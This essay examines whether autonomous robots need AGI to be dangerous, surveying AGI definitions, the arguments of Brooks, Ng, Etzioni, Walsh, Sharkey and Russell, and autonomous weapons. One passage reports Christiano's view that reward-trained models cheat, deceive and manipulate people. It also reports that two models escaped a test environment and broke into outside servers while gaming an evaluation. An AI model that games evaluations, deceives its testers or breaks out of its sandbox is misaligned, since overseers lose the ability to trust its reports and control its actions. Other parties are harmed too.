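# Whether Dangerous Autonomous Robots Require Artificial General Intelligence

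## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Autonomous robots are machines that sense their surroundings and act on them without a person controlling each movement. Examples include self-driving cars, self-driving warehouse carts, and weapons that pick their own targets. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of mental tasks a person can, and on most definitions nobody has built it yet. Some researchers think robots cannot become dangerous in their own right until someone builds AGI. Others answer that a weapon with very simple software can already kill without anyone approving the attack. A third group thinks the harm a robot can do to people depends on a few specific abilities more than on whether its intelligence is general.

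### The claim as a conditional

The claim that AGI must come first treats AGI as a necessary condition for danger. This means that no robot can cause a given level of harm unless AGI exists. A necessary condition may not be sufficient. For example, a person needs a ticket to win a lottery, but most tickets lose.

The claim that dangerous robots require AGI does not imply anything about whether AGI would make robots dangerous. A person could accept the claim and expect AGI to be harmless, or reject it and still think AGI is the worst danger. The many arguments that AGI would be dangerous therefore do not support the claim, because they address whether AGI is sufficient for harm, not whether it is necessary.

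One robot that causes a given level of harm in a world without AGI refutes the claim for that level. A long record with no such robot does not prove the claim, because the claim is about what robots can do, and perhaps nobody has yet built or deployed a robot capable of that harm.

People who find the claim reassuring usually add a second premise, that AGI does not exist, and conclude that the danger lies in the future. The argument works only if "AGI" means the same thing in both premises, which is harder to ensure than it seems.

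### Four levels of harm

The claim is neither true nor false until someone specifies which harm "dangerous" refers to. There are at least four possibilities.

1. An isolated accident: a factory arm crushes a technician who has stepped inside its safety fence.
2. Wrongful or mass killing by a weapon its owners launched: a drone sent to hunt army trucks dives into a school bus.
3. Runaway behaviour, in which a machine goes on acting in ways its operators do not want and cannot stop in time: a sentry robot keeps firing because the order to cease never reaches it.
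4. Robots that sustain themselves and that nobody can stop: machines recharge, repair and replace themselves while defeating every attempt to switch them off.

"Dangerous robots require AGI" can therefore mean four different necessity claims, and some may be true while others are false. AGI might be unnecessary for an accident but necessary for a self-sustaining robot population. Two people who agree about every actual machine can still disagree about the sentence if one is thinking of the bus and the other of an uprising.

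If AGI is necessary for runaway behaviour (level 3), it is also necessary for robots that nobody can stop (level 4), because such robots are out of control by definition. But the claim could be false at level 3 and still true at level 4. For example, a sentry robot without AGI that fired out of control all night until its battery ran out would refute the claim only at level 3.

At Level 2, a person decides to launch the weapon, but that decision does not always determine whom it hits. The Turkish news outlet Anews, reporting on treaty talks in November 2026, noted that someone who operates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. In such cases, part of the outcome depends on the machine, so the danger does not come entirely from the person who launched it.

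The definition of runaway behaviour should also include the words "whatever the cause", so that it covers behaviour caused by a jammed radio as well as behaviour a machine has planned itself. If the term applied only to machines that scheme to escape, it would presuppose intelligence, and the necessity claim would be true almost by definition.

### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and AGI

Narrow AI is software built for one task or a small set of tasks, such as recognising vehicles in an image. It can still perform those tasks very well. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, sorts systems by how well they perform and, separately, by how wide a range of tasks they cover. It classes AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, as narrow but gives it the top performance rating, "superhuman". The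 framework would probably class a fully self-driving car as narrow too, so a heavy machine could move at speed among people without a driver or general intelligence.

General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, but they need not match people at all of them. Most are language models, and the same one may write code, summarise a contract and describe a photograph. In 2023 Morris and colleagues ranked ChatGPT and its rivals of the time as "Emerging AGI", the lowest rank above "no AI" on their scale for general systems. Systems at this rank equal an unskilled person, or do somewhat better, across a wide range of mental tasks.

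Researchers have long disagreed about what counts as artificial general intelligence. The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 article about military technology, to describe systems usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. Later definitions focused less on industrial and military uses and more on cognition in general.

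The DeepMind scheme defines the ranks above "emerging" by percentile. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a system that outperforms everybody is a superintelligence. Morris and colleagues thought "competent" best matched most older ideas of AGI. They held that AGI requires the ability to learn new tasks and to know when to ask a person for help, but does not require physical ability, although that makes a system more general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel later criticised the scheme for dividing generality into only two categories, and proposed five grades based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

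*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) builds on the tests psychologists give to people. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits this into ten abilities, including reasoning, visual processing, working memory and speed, each weighted 10%, so a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Those scores are from October 2025, and several generations of models have come out since, but the scope of the definition has lasted. It deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, because it aims to measure a mind and not the quality of its motors and sensors.

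DeepMind's researchers have since shifted somewhat on this. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2023 framework, lists ten mental faculties and proposes comparing AI systems on each of them with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. One faculty, "generation", covers the production of outputs, and the detailed list includes motor control under it, the ability to move "a body or robotic actuators". The paper mentions touch and smell as possibly useful but proposes no separate tests for them.

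Others require much more physical ability of AGI. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests for AGI, one of which is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Morris and colleagues pointed out that a system would need a robot body to do this. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, defined AGI at Davos in January 2026 as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, then added "physical intelligence" to that, saying that robotics was still a long way off. Marcus published a transcript of the remarks in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*.

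For an argument about robots, whether AGI must include physical abilities matters more than the choice of percentile. Under the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues, a system could score 100% and still be unable to pick up a cup. AGI could then exist for years without any robot being able to make much use of it, and it would be far from sufficient for most physical harm. If the definition of AGI includes the cooking test, the necessity claim implies that no robot can be dangerous until some machine can cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

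Defenders of the claim face an unavoidable trade-off when they define "AGI". The more abilities the definition requires, the more the claim asserts and the easier it is to refute, since one dangerous robot would disprove it if no machine yet had all those abilities. A less demanding definition makes the claim harder to refute but less reassuring, since the condition was already met in 2023 if "Emerging AGI" is enough.

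### Whether AGI exists in December 2026

Before OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, few people disputed the premise that AGI does not exist. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" but closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived (Revell 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

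Neither of them offered a test that Astra had passed. Marcus complained that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions" and said Astra met only one or two points of a ten-point definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder and one of the people who coined the term, called such announcements premature in a Financial Times interview, summarised in CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), Legg thought Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own definition, which concerns most economically valuable work.

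Legg distinguishes two levels of AGI. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds have done, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Under the proposed test for minimal AGI, a system must pass a broad set of ordinary human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must search for months without finding a weak point. In December 2025 Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with the 50% figure, according to CNA.

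Hassabis, by contrast, has brought the date forward. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that his forecast went from five to ten years in December 2025, to around 2030 in May 2026, to two or three years in October. It also reports that Hassabis meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention, which is a reason to be a little cautious about the exact numbers. In April he still saw gaps in continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning.

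Hassabis's test for AGI is still demanding. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A robot probably would not need to pass that test before it could run over a crowd. The October reports also give only the cognitive half of the definition, so it is unclear whether the shorter forecast covers the physical intelligence that Hassabis asked for at Davos. A robot with general cognitive ability but poor dexterity is a different hazard from one that also has good dexterity.

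By the standards of Legg, Hassabis and Marcus, AGI does not exist in December 2026. Marcus expects that it still won't exist at the end of the decade. If Legg and Hassabis, the two DeepMind founders, are right, the necessity claim would no longer be reassuring in about two or three years, even if it is true at every level of harm.

### Autonomy and intelligence

Autonomy here means acting without a person's approval. Intelligence means the range of problems a system can solve and how well it solves them. Much of the confusion about robots comes from treating autonomy as a high degree of intelligence. A land mine is highly autonomous but solves no problems. Once a soldier has buried it, nobody decides when it explodes or under whom. AlphaFold is the reverse case, since it predicts protein structures better than any scientist but cannot act physically.

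In ordinary use, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though governments still argue over the legal definition. According to Anews, not all such weapons rely on AI. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that militaries have had autonomous weapons for decades and that the early ones were comparatively simple.

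Autonomous systems differ in how much they decide for themselves, and AI tends to widen the scope of their decisions. Wood and colleagues distinguish weapons that make only the final choice of target, within limits people set beforehand, from systems that receive a broad goal and plan the whole attack themselves. The second kind needs far more capable software, but neither involves a person at the moment of the strike.

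Definitions of AGI also differ in how they treat autonomy, which is another reason people misunderstand each other. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems", so a very capable model that only answers questions would not qualify. The psychological approach of Hendrycks and colleagues does not include independent action, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the approach does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

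Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from a person doing everything to an AI acting entirely alone. Designers and users choose where a system sits on that scale, so they could build an AGI and use it only as a tool.

The same paper links the two scales in one place, which a defender of the necessity claim might cite. It predicts that full autonomy will become workable only with "virtuoso" AGI or superintelligence. But it uses "full autonomy" to mean a system that acts as people would want without constant supervision and consults them when it should. The prediction is therefore about when it becomes sensible to leave a general system unsupervised. An owner can already leave a much cruder machine unsupervised, and armies have done so with mines for generations.

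## The view that general intelligence must come first

The case for the necessity claim comes mostly from people who build AI or robots. They made it between 2014 and 2017, in response to warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others that AI might end humanity. They seldom used the term AGI and wrote instead about "volitional", "human-level" or "evil" AI, so a reader has to work out which of the four levels of harm each argument covers.

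### Brooks's three requirements

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the most detailed version of this view. His company iRobot made the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba, and by 2014 he had moved to Rethink Robotics, which made a factory robot called Baxter. That November, in his essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014, republished by Robohub), he argued that nobody needed to worry about malevolent AI for the next few hundred years.

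Brooks started from what machine learning could do at the time. Deep learning, which trains layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, had become good at classifying inputs and fitting curves to data. A network could label a photograph as a cat, or predict from a rising temperature that a jet engine part was about to fail. Brooks held that this ability gives a machine no intent or overarching goal. The network also cannot explain its answer, or work out what would follow if the answer were false. It can label cats correctly without understanding that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. He thought faster computers would not fill these gaps.

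Brooks argued that machines lack what they would need to be malevolent. To be evil towards people, a machine would have to intend something and understand what people want and how they behave. To succeed, it would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and an understanding of humans deep enough to outwit them.

Brooks then argued that each of these is a hard problem of its own, and he compared them with a problem in flight. Engineers had built winged aircraft for over a century before Russ Tedrake's group at MIT got one to land on a branch, as birds do constantly. Faster computers helped, but the advance came from working out the mathematics of how a wing stalls. Brooks thought each of his three requirements was much harder than that and would take thousands of scientists and engineers "most likely, centuries". He wrote that with spectacular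 luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years, or by 2044.

His main example was the Roomba, which he thought had perhaps more volition than any other robot then in use. It comes out on a schedule, steers around furniture that someone has moved, and avoids falling down stairs. When its acoustic sensors detect dirt rattling in the airflow, it circles the spot until the rattling fades. But it has no concept of a person. It treats a human foot like any other obstacle, whereas even a sheep recognises humans as a special kind of thing. It also has no information that houses exist, or that the people in them have anything to do with the dirt.

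Brooks wrote that "no one is really trying" to give the Roomba broad knowledge from another system, such as IBM's question-answering program Watson, because the difficulties were enormous and the benefits unclear. Researchers had known for decades about the symbol grounding problem, the difficulty of connecting words and symbols to the things they stand for. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years writing down common sense as millions of logical sentences, but Brooks judged that no AI system had gained even a simple understanding of the world from it.

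The three requirements do not match every definition of AGI, since some definitions leave out physical ability. A machine might also meet all three without being able to prove a theorem or draft a contract. Brooks's list supports the necessity claim only if nothing short of general intelligence could understand the world and outwit people. That is plausible, but Brooks assumed it more than he argued for it.

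### Ng's comparison with Mars

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In 2015 and 2016 he repeatedly compared fearing dangerous AI to fearing overpopulation on Mars. He gave his fullest explanation in an interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, where he said that people may colonise Mars in a few hundred years and that overcrowding and pollution may then kill many of them, but that nobody can do anything productive about that today.

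Ng used the comparison to argue that researchers had nothing useful to work on yet, because he saw no realistic path from the software of the time to software that turns evil. He guessed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but added that he didn't know.

Ng used machine translation as evidence that there was no known path to human-level AI. The best systems had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need ideas nobody had yet.

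Andrew Ng compared different fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. On the question-and-answer site Quora, he applied the comparison to "evil superintelligence" and added that such fears were already leading policymakers to spend resources on a phantom (*Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*). At a conference in March 2016, he applied it to robots: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

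This difference in wording matters because a superintelligence is by definition more than an AGI, so an evil one must have general intelligence, while a killer robot only has to be able to kill. In the 2016 version, Ng allowed that robots might some day be intelligent enough for people to worry about being killed by them, which treats intelligence as what makes a robot lethal. Yet Higginbotham also reports Ng's example of a self-driving car that meets a construction worker. A human driver understands a raised hand, but for the car, Ng suggested that the worker carry a Wi-Fi beacon or something similar that it could read. The danger in that example comes from the car having too little intelligence.

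The comparison also assumes that the harm would come slowly. A colony on Mars would fill up over decades, so its inhabitants could respond as it happened, but a weapon can be dangerous on the day somebody switches it on. If the harm comes suddenly, people have a reason to prepare before they know every step that would lead to it.

Ng has since become sceptical of the term AGI itself. In 2026 he complained that businesses promise AGI within a few quarters by using a much less demanding definition than the usual one, which he takes to be AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

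### Etzioni's survey and the reply

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed others in his field to challenge *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about the dangers of AI that surpasses people. Etzioni asked when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", which he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He concluded that few experts see AI as a threat to humanity.

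Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had answered the survey, objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Bostrom had asked about the threat directly, in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's own figures would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

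They also argued that a danger can't be ignored just because it is distant, since the same reasoning would dismiss climate change. And they doubted that anyone could be sure this danger was distant. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Etzioni replied on November 2. He apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that the rest would become clear in time.

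Dafoe and Russell were right that the survey's question about dates cannot show what people think about danger. The Rutherford story is weaker evidence, because it is a single case and other technologies, such as fusion power, have taken far longer than their advocates predicted. Nobody can check the survey's most popular answer before 2041 unless superintelligence arrives first.

The reply weakens Brooks's argument more than Etzioni's. Brooks took malevolence to be the danger and asked what a machine would need to be malevolent. Dafoe and Russell held that the risk does not depend on malevolence. It comes from deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, with unpredictable and perhaps irreversible results. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described this problem in 1960. If Dafoe and Russell are right, a badly chosen objective and enough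 ability to pursue it are sufficient for a machine to harm people.

Even so, Dafoe and Russell kept the assumption that the dangerous machine is more intelligent than its makers. Both sides were arguing about superintelligence and when it might come, and neither discussed a drone with an image classifier and a warhead. Their reply is consistent with the claim that robots nobody can stop would require general intelligence.

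### Harm without malice

Most of the ways a robot can hurt someone involve no malice. The Roomba has no concept of people, so it can neither hate them nor take care around them. It is harmless because it is light and slow. A ten-tonne machine with the same software would be dangerous because it had no concept of people. Baxter could not understand people either, but Brooks's engineers had built it to stop and back away when its arm hit someone. This single reflex has little to do with how general the robot's intelligence is.

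Brooks himself does not think killing requires general intelligence. In a December 2017 blog post, he wrote that engineers could develop swarms of killer drones without anything practitioners would call AI. He compared this to the Moon landings and precise cruise missiles, both of which came before modern machine learning. He argued that banning AI in weapons would be futile because arms makers could get the same behaviour by other means, and that people who dislike what such weapons do should try to ban that behaviour instead.

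So the most careful argument for the necessity claim comes from someone who rejects the claim at level 2, wrongful or mass killing by a weapon its owners launched. The philosopher Don Howard, another sceptic, took a similar position in a blog post answering a 2017 speech by Musk. Howard dismissed an AI apocalypse as fiction and complained that the obsession with it distracts people from real problems, listing autonomous weapons first.

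The claim is narrower and much stronger if it excludes levels 1 and 2. Robots that nobody can stop would have to withstand opponents who look for their weaknesses. People could wait for the robots' motors to wear out if the robots cannot replace them, or forge orders if the robots cannot detect forgeries. Because the defenders can keep changing tactics, one missing ability might be enough to defeat the robots, and a machine with no such gap would begin to resemble a general intelligence. Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI similarly gives teams of people months to find a weak point. Brooks's requirements fit this case well, because the robots would need an understanding of the world to find power and shelter, good hands to repair themselves, and an understanding of people to anticipate the next attack.

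The same reasoning does not apply to level 3, runaway behaviour. A machine that runs out of control for an hour only has to withstand its operators' attempts to stop it during that hour. It can do so without outwitting anyone, because a broken radio link may be enough to make those attempts fail.

### Whether a hard problem is a distant one

Brooks and Ng both inferred that a solution is far off because the problem is hard. But how long a hard problem takes also depends on how many people work on it and whether they find a shortcut, which are both hard to predict.

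The Robohub essay contains evidence against its own timescale. Brooks cited a review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, and both tended to expect it 15 to 25 years from the time of their prediction. Brooks concluded that everyone is guessing, which is as good a reason to distrust his own estimate of "most likely, centuries" as it is to distrust a confident short forecast. A few lines after giving that estimate, he called the timescale of AI "a completely open question".

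Brooks and Ng both expected that progress would require new ideas as well as more computing power. They were partly right. In 2017, within three years of Brooks's essay, researchers at Google published a new idea, the transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models. After that, researchers made much of their progress by adding data and computing power, which is close to what Brooks had called magical thinking.

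The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to report on the state of AI every five years. The latest report attributes the main advances in generative AI since 2021 to this scaling, according to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. The panel's chair, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, gave a talk on the report in November. According to the announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the talk was due to address why people in the field had underestimated how far scaling would go. The panel also finds that scaling is now running into limits of data and computing power, so nobody can safely extrapolate from the past five years either.

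### What has happened to the requirements since 2014

Many people are now trying to combine broad knowledge with robots. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes how OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for the physical world, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. *China's Embodied AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, documents official Chinese support for embodied AI (AI in physical machines such as robots and drones), both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI.

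Howard had made a broader version of the same claim in 2017. He wrote that no one was trying to build a universal AI, because the market wanted specialised systems and specialised intelligence nearly always does a job better. DeepMind and OpenAI were already trying to build one. Later developments have also weakened his economic argument. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes Wooldridge as saying that powerful general-purpose tools have gone from speculation to everyday use by millions since 2021. Even if Howard had been right that specialised systems are usually better, robots could still have been dangerous, because a specialised system can kill.

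All this effort has not yet produced a competent general-purpose robot. After the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reported that machines able to act in the world without task-specific programming are still a long way off, and that roboticists disagree about how to get there. Speakers at a Beijing conference in August put embodied AI at least five years behind language models, according to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026). They blamed scarce data, small models and fragmented technical systems. These assessments support Brooks on the difficulty, but they give much less support to a delay of centuries.

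Brooks has proved most clearly right about the requirement for hands. The top robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand, according to Hindustan Times, but this claim concerns only the hardware. In a recent benchmark, the best language model completed 61 of 100 trials with a simulated humanoid, and all the models had persistent trouble with grasping, as Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Several companies hoped to teach humanoid robots by showing them video of people at work. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued that this would fail because human dexterity depends on touch, which video does not record. A robot too clumsy to act malevolently can still injure people by falling on them, and in the same essay Brooks advised staying at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot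 for this reason.

Brooks's premise about goals has held up less well. It was fair when "deep learning" mostly meant networks that label images. Developers now also train models by rewarding them for results. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods, argues that this produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also report that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), two OpenAI models left an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's servers while trying to cheat on an evaluation, although nobody had ordered them to.

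A goal is dangerous when the machine keeps working towards a result its operators don't want, whether or not that counts as volition. Christiano's evidence is about this behaviour. A defender of Brooks could reply that pursuing a score is no more volition than a Roomba circling a patch of dirt, which may be true but does little for the argument. The better reply is that these models were acting on computer networks, where they didn't need hands.

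Christiano's evidence also undercuts the practical point of Ng's comparison. Ng saw nothing useful to do because he saw no path to a machine that turns against people. Researchers now have models that deceive their testers, so they can study how training produced the deception and test remedies, although Christiano thinks no current remedy is reliable.

### The AI100 reports of 2016 and 2026

AI100 began in 2014, the year of Brooks's essay, and its first panel took a similar view. The panel's 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The panel wrote that nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to in the near future.

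The third report came out on November 10, 2026. Its panel of 12 included Wooldridge, Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. According to Smith, one of its 12 main findings is that AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging. Another is that military AI has gone from speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts". A third is that cybersecurity is an area where powerful AI systems might themselves cause real-world harm.

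The panel became much more worried even though none of the 12 findings is that AGI, the supposed precondition, has arrived. The finding about weapons counts against the claim that AGI is necessary at level 2. The finding about science fiction is harder to apply, because a model that cheats on a test has a goal but may have that goal only while the test lasts, and the 2016 panel was writing about self-sustaining, long-term goals. The two reports are therefore compatible on whether machines with such goals exist. The 2026 report also lists embodied AI among the most inspiring grand challenges still open, according to a notice on Robohub.

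## The view that narrow autonomy is enough

Toby Walsh, a member of the 2026 AI100 panel, has argued for about ten years that a robot does not need to be intelligent to be dangerous. "It is stupid AI that I fear currently," he wrote in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*. If he is right, a weapon with narrow AI can do great harm long before anyone builds AGI.

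People who hold this view make two separate arguments. The first is that a machine that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier will kill civilians. The second is that if weapons need no operators, a few people can launch as many as they can buy. The second argument applies even if every weapon does exactly what its owners want.

### Machines too limited to choose targets

Walsh holds that a machine's danger comes more from its autonomy than from its intelligence. According to CIO, he told a conference in Canberra that a very intelligent program may have few consequences, but a dumb drone with the power to decide who lives and dies is a serious worry.

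Walsh (2022), in *'Killer robots' will be nothing like the movies show*, put sentient humanoid robots with evil intent many decades away, if not centuries. Brooks drew comfort from a similar estimate, but Walsh concluded that people should worry about machines with no intent at all. He predicted in Vice's *Australia's Leading AI Expert Is Worried the Army Is Creating Terminator* that the early ones would be "simply incompetent".

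Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, warned in *The grim reality of robots at war* (2008) that armies were about to let machines "not bright enough to be called stupid" make decisions about killing. He imagined a robot in a war zone shooting a child who was holding out her ice cream to share with it.

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and to spare soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, listed three things a robot would need in order to do this:

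- **Adequate senses.** Cameras and infrared sensors may show that something is human, but they reveal little else about it.
- **A definition of a civilian that a programmer can turn into code.** The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol says only that a civilian is someone who is not a combatant.
- **Common sense and awareness of the battlefield.** A robot with perfect eyesight would still have to work out what the people in front of it were doing.

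He used the Israeli Harpy as an example. It is a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. The Harpy detects a radar signal, checks it against a database and dives on the radar unless the signal is friendly. It can't distinguish an anti-aircraft battery's radar from one on the roof of a school.

Sharkey also divided proportionality, the rule that harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain, into an easy part and a hard part. Software can help with the easy part by choosing a bomb that does less damage. Near a school with 200 children, for example, a less destructive bomb might kill 50 of them instead of all 200. The hard part is deciding whether to attack at all, which Sharkey thought only an accountable commander could do.

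The missing definition matters less than it did in 2012, because a neural network can learn categories from labelled examples without a written definition. The difficulty of judging proportionality has diminished less. In June 2023 Stuart Russell, who had disputed Etzioni's survey, told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that developers already test AI systems for something like the ability to distinguish targets. But he said that whether an attack is necessary and proportionate depends on the whole military situation, and he doubted that anyone could reproduce enough such situations in a laboratory to test a machine's judgement.

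Enemies can also exploit a machine's limits. Russell described experiments in which researchers made changes, invisible to people, to an image of a school bus, and a classifier then labeled it an ostrich. Others put faint markings on a plastic turtle that caused a classifier to label it a rifle. Russell suggested that in a war, someone who had obtained a weapon's recognition software could print a pattern on lampposts that made the weapon mistake them for tanks and attack them. A weapon that performs well in tests may therefore do much worse against an opponent who has studied it.

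Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, extended the argument beyond weapons in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), where he held that the threat comes from machines that are too dumb. When people see how well a narrow system performs, as IBM's Deep Blue did at chess, they assume it must be clever in other ways too, and use it where it doesn't work. Bundy wanted AI systems to recognise when they are outside their expertise and warn their users.

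Bundy thought dumb machines endangered individuals but not humanity, except for a dumb machine that controls weapons of mass destruction. In his view, the United States came close to building one with the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983. Satellites would have detected a Soviet launch and lasers would have destroyed the missiles within seconds, too quickly for a person to approve. He and other computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably trigger the nuclear war that the shield was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but the people in charge of those systems could call off the response.

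*Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, an essay by a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, goes further than Bundy about AGI. It argues that computers will never match all human mental faculties because they lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. It still warns that badly designed autonomous weapons could rapidly escalate a conflict to catastrophe when they face each other. Many researchers would reject the essay's case against AGI, but its two claims are consistent, so someone who is certain that AGI will never exist can still have a reason to fear robots.

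### Whether better software would remove the danger

People also kill civilians by mistake, so a machine's errors alone do not show that it is worse than a soldier. Some of Walsh's own evidence comes from drones with human pilots. At the Canberra conference, he cited leaked Pentagon papers, which he said showed that nine out of ten people killed by these drones in Somalia and elsewhere were not the intended targets.

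Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) accepts that people make such errors too, but argues that algorithmic errors spread further. It compares human error to mailing a letter and algorithmic error to tweeting. A soldier who mistakes a toy gun for a rifle makes that mistake once, in one place, whereas 10,000 drones running the same software may all make it on the same day.

The incompetence argument also gets weaker as software improves. If a weapon is dangerous because it is stupid, a smarter one should be safer, and an AGI might be safest of all. Advocates of autonomous weapons make a similar argument when they say that accurate machines would spare civilians. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell writes that he has come to think campaigners made a "strategic mistake" by concentrating on accidental targeting, partly because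 it diverts attention from what the weapons could do when they hit their intended targets.

Accuracy might not be enough even for a careful army. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports a lecture in which he described a young girl he met as a soldier, who would have counted as an enemy combatant under the rules of war. His Army team never considered shooting her, but Scharre believes that a robot programmed to follow those rules would have fired. The robot would not have misidentified her, so a better camera or classifier would not have prevented the mistake.

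### Weapons that need no operators

Russell's argument applies even to autonomous weapons that make no mistakes. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he compared such weapons to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software contains a loop that amounts to "for i = 1 to 1 billion, do". If Google needs more capacity, it buys more computers. Russell said that once a machine can kill without supervision, its owner can multiply the killing in the same way.

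Suppose five people prepare and launch an attack in which all the weapons fly at once, and each piloted weapon needs its own pilot for the whole flight.

| Weapons in the air | People needed if each weapon has a pilot | People needed if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 100,005 | 5 |

Making 10 weapons autonomous removes the need for 10 operators, which hardly matters to anyone who can recruit a dozen people. With 100,000 weapons, autonomy replaces as many operators as there are people in a small city, and a team of five can manage with each member responsible for 20,000 weapons.

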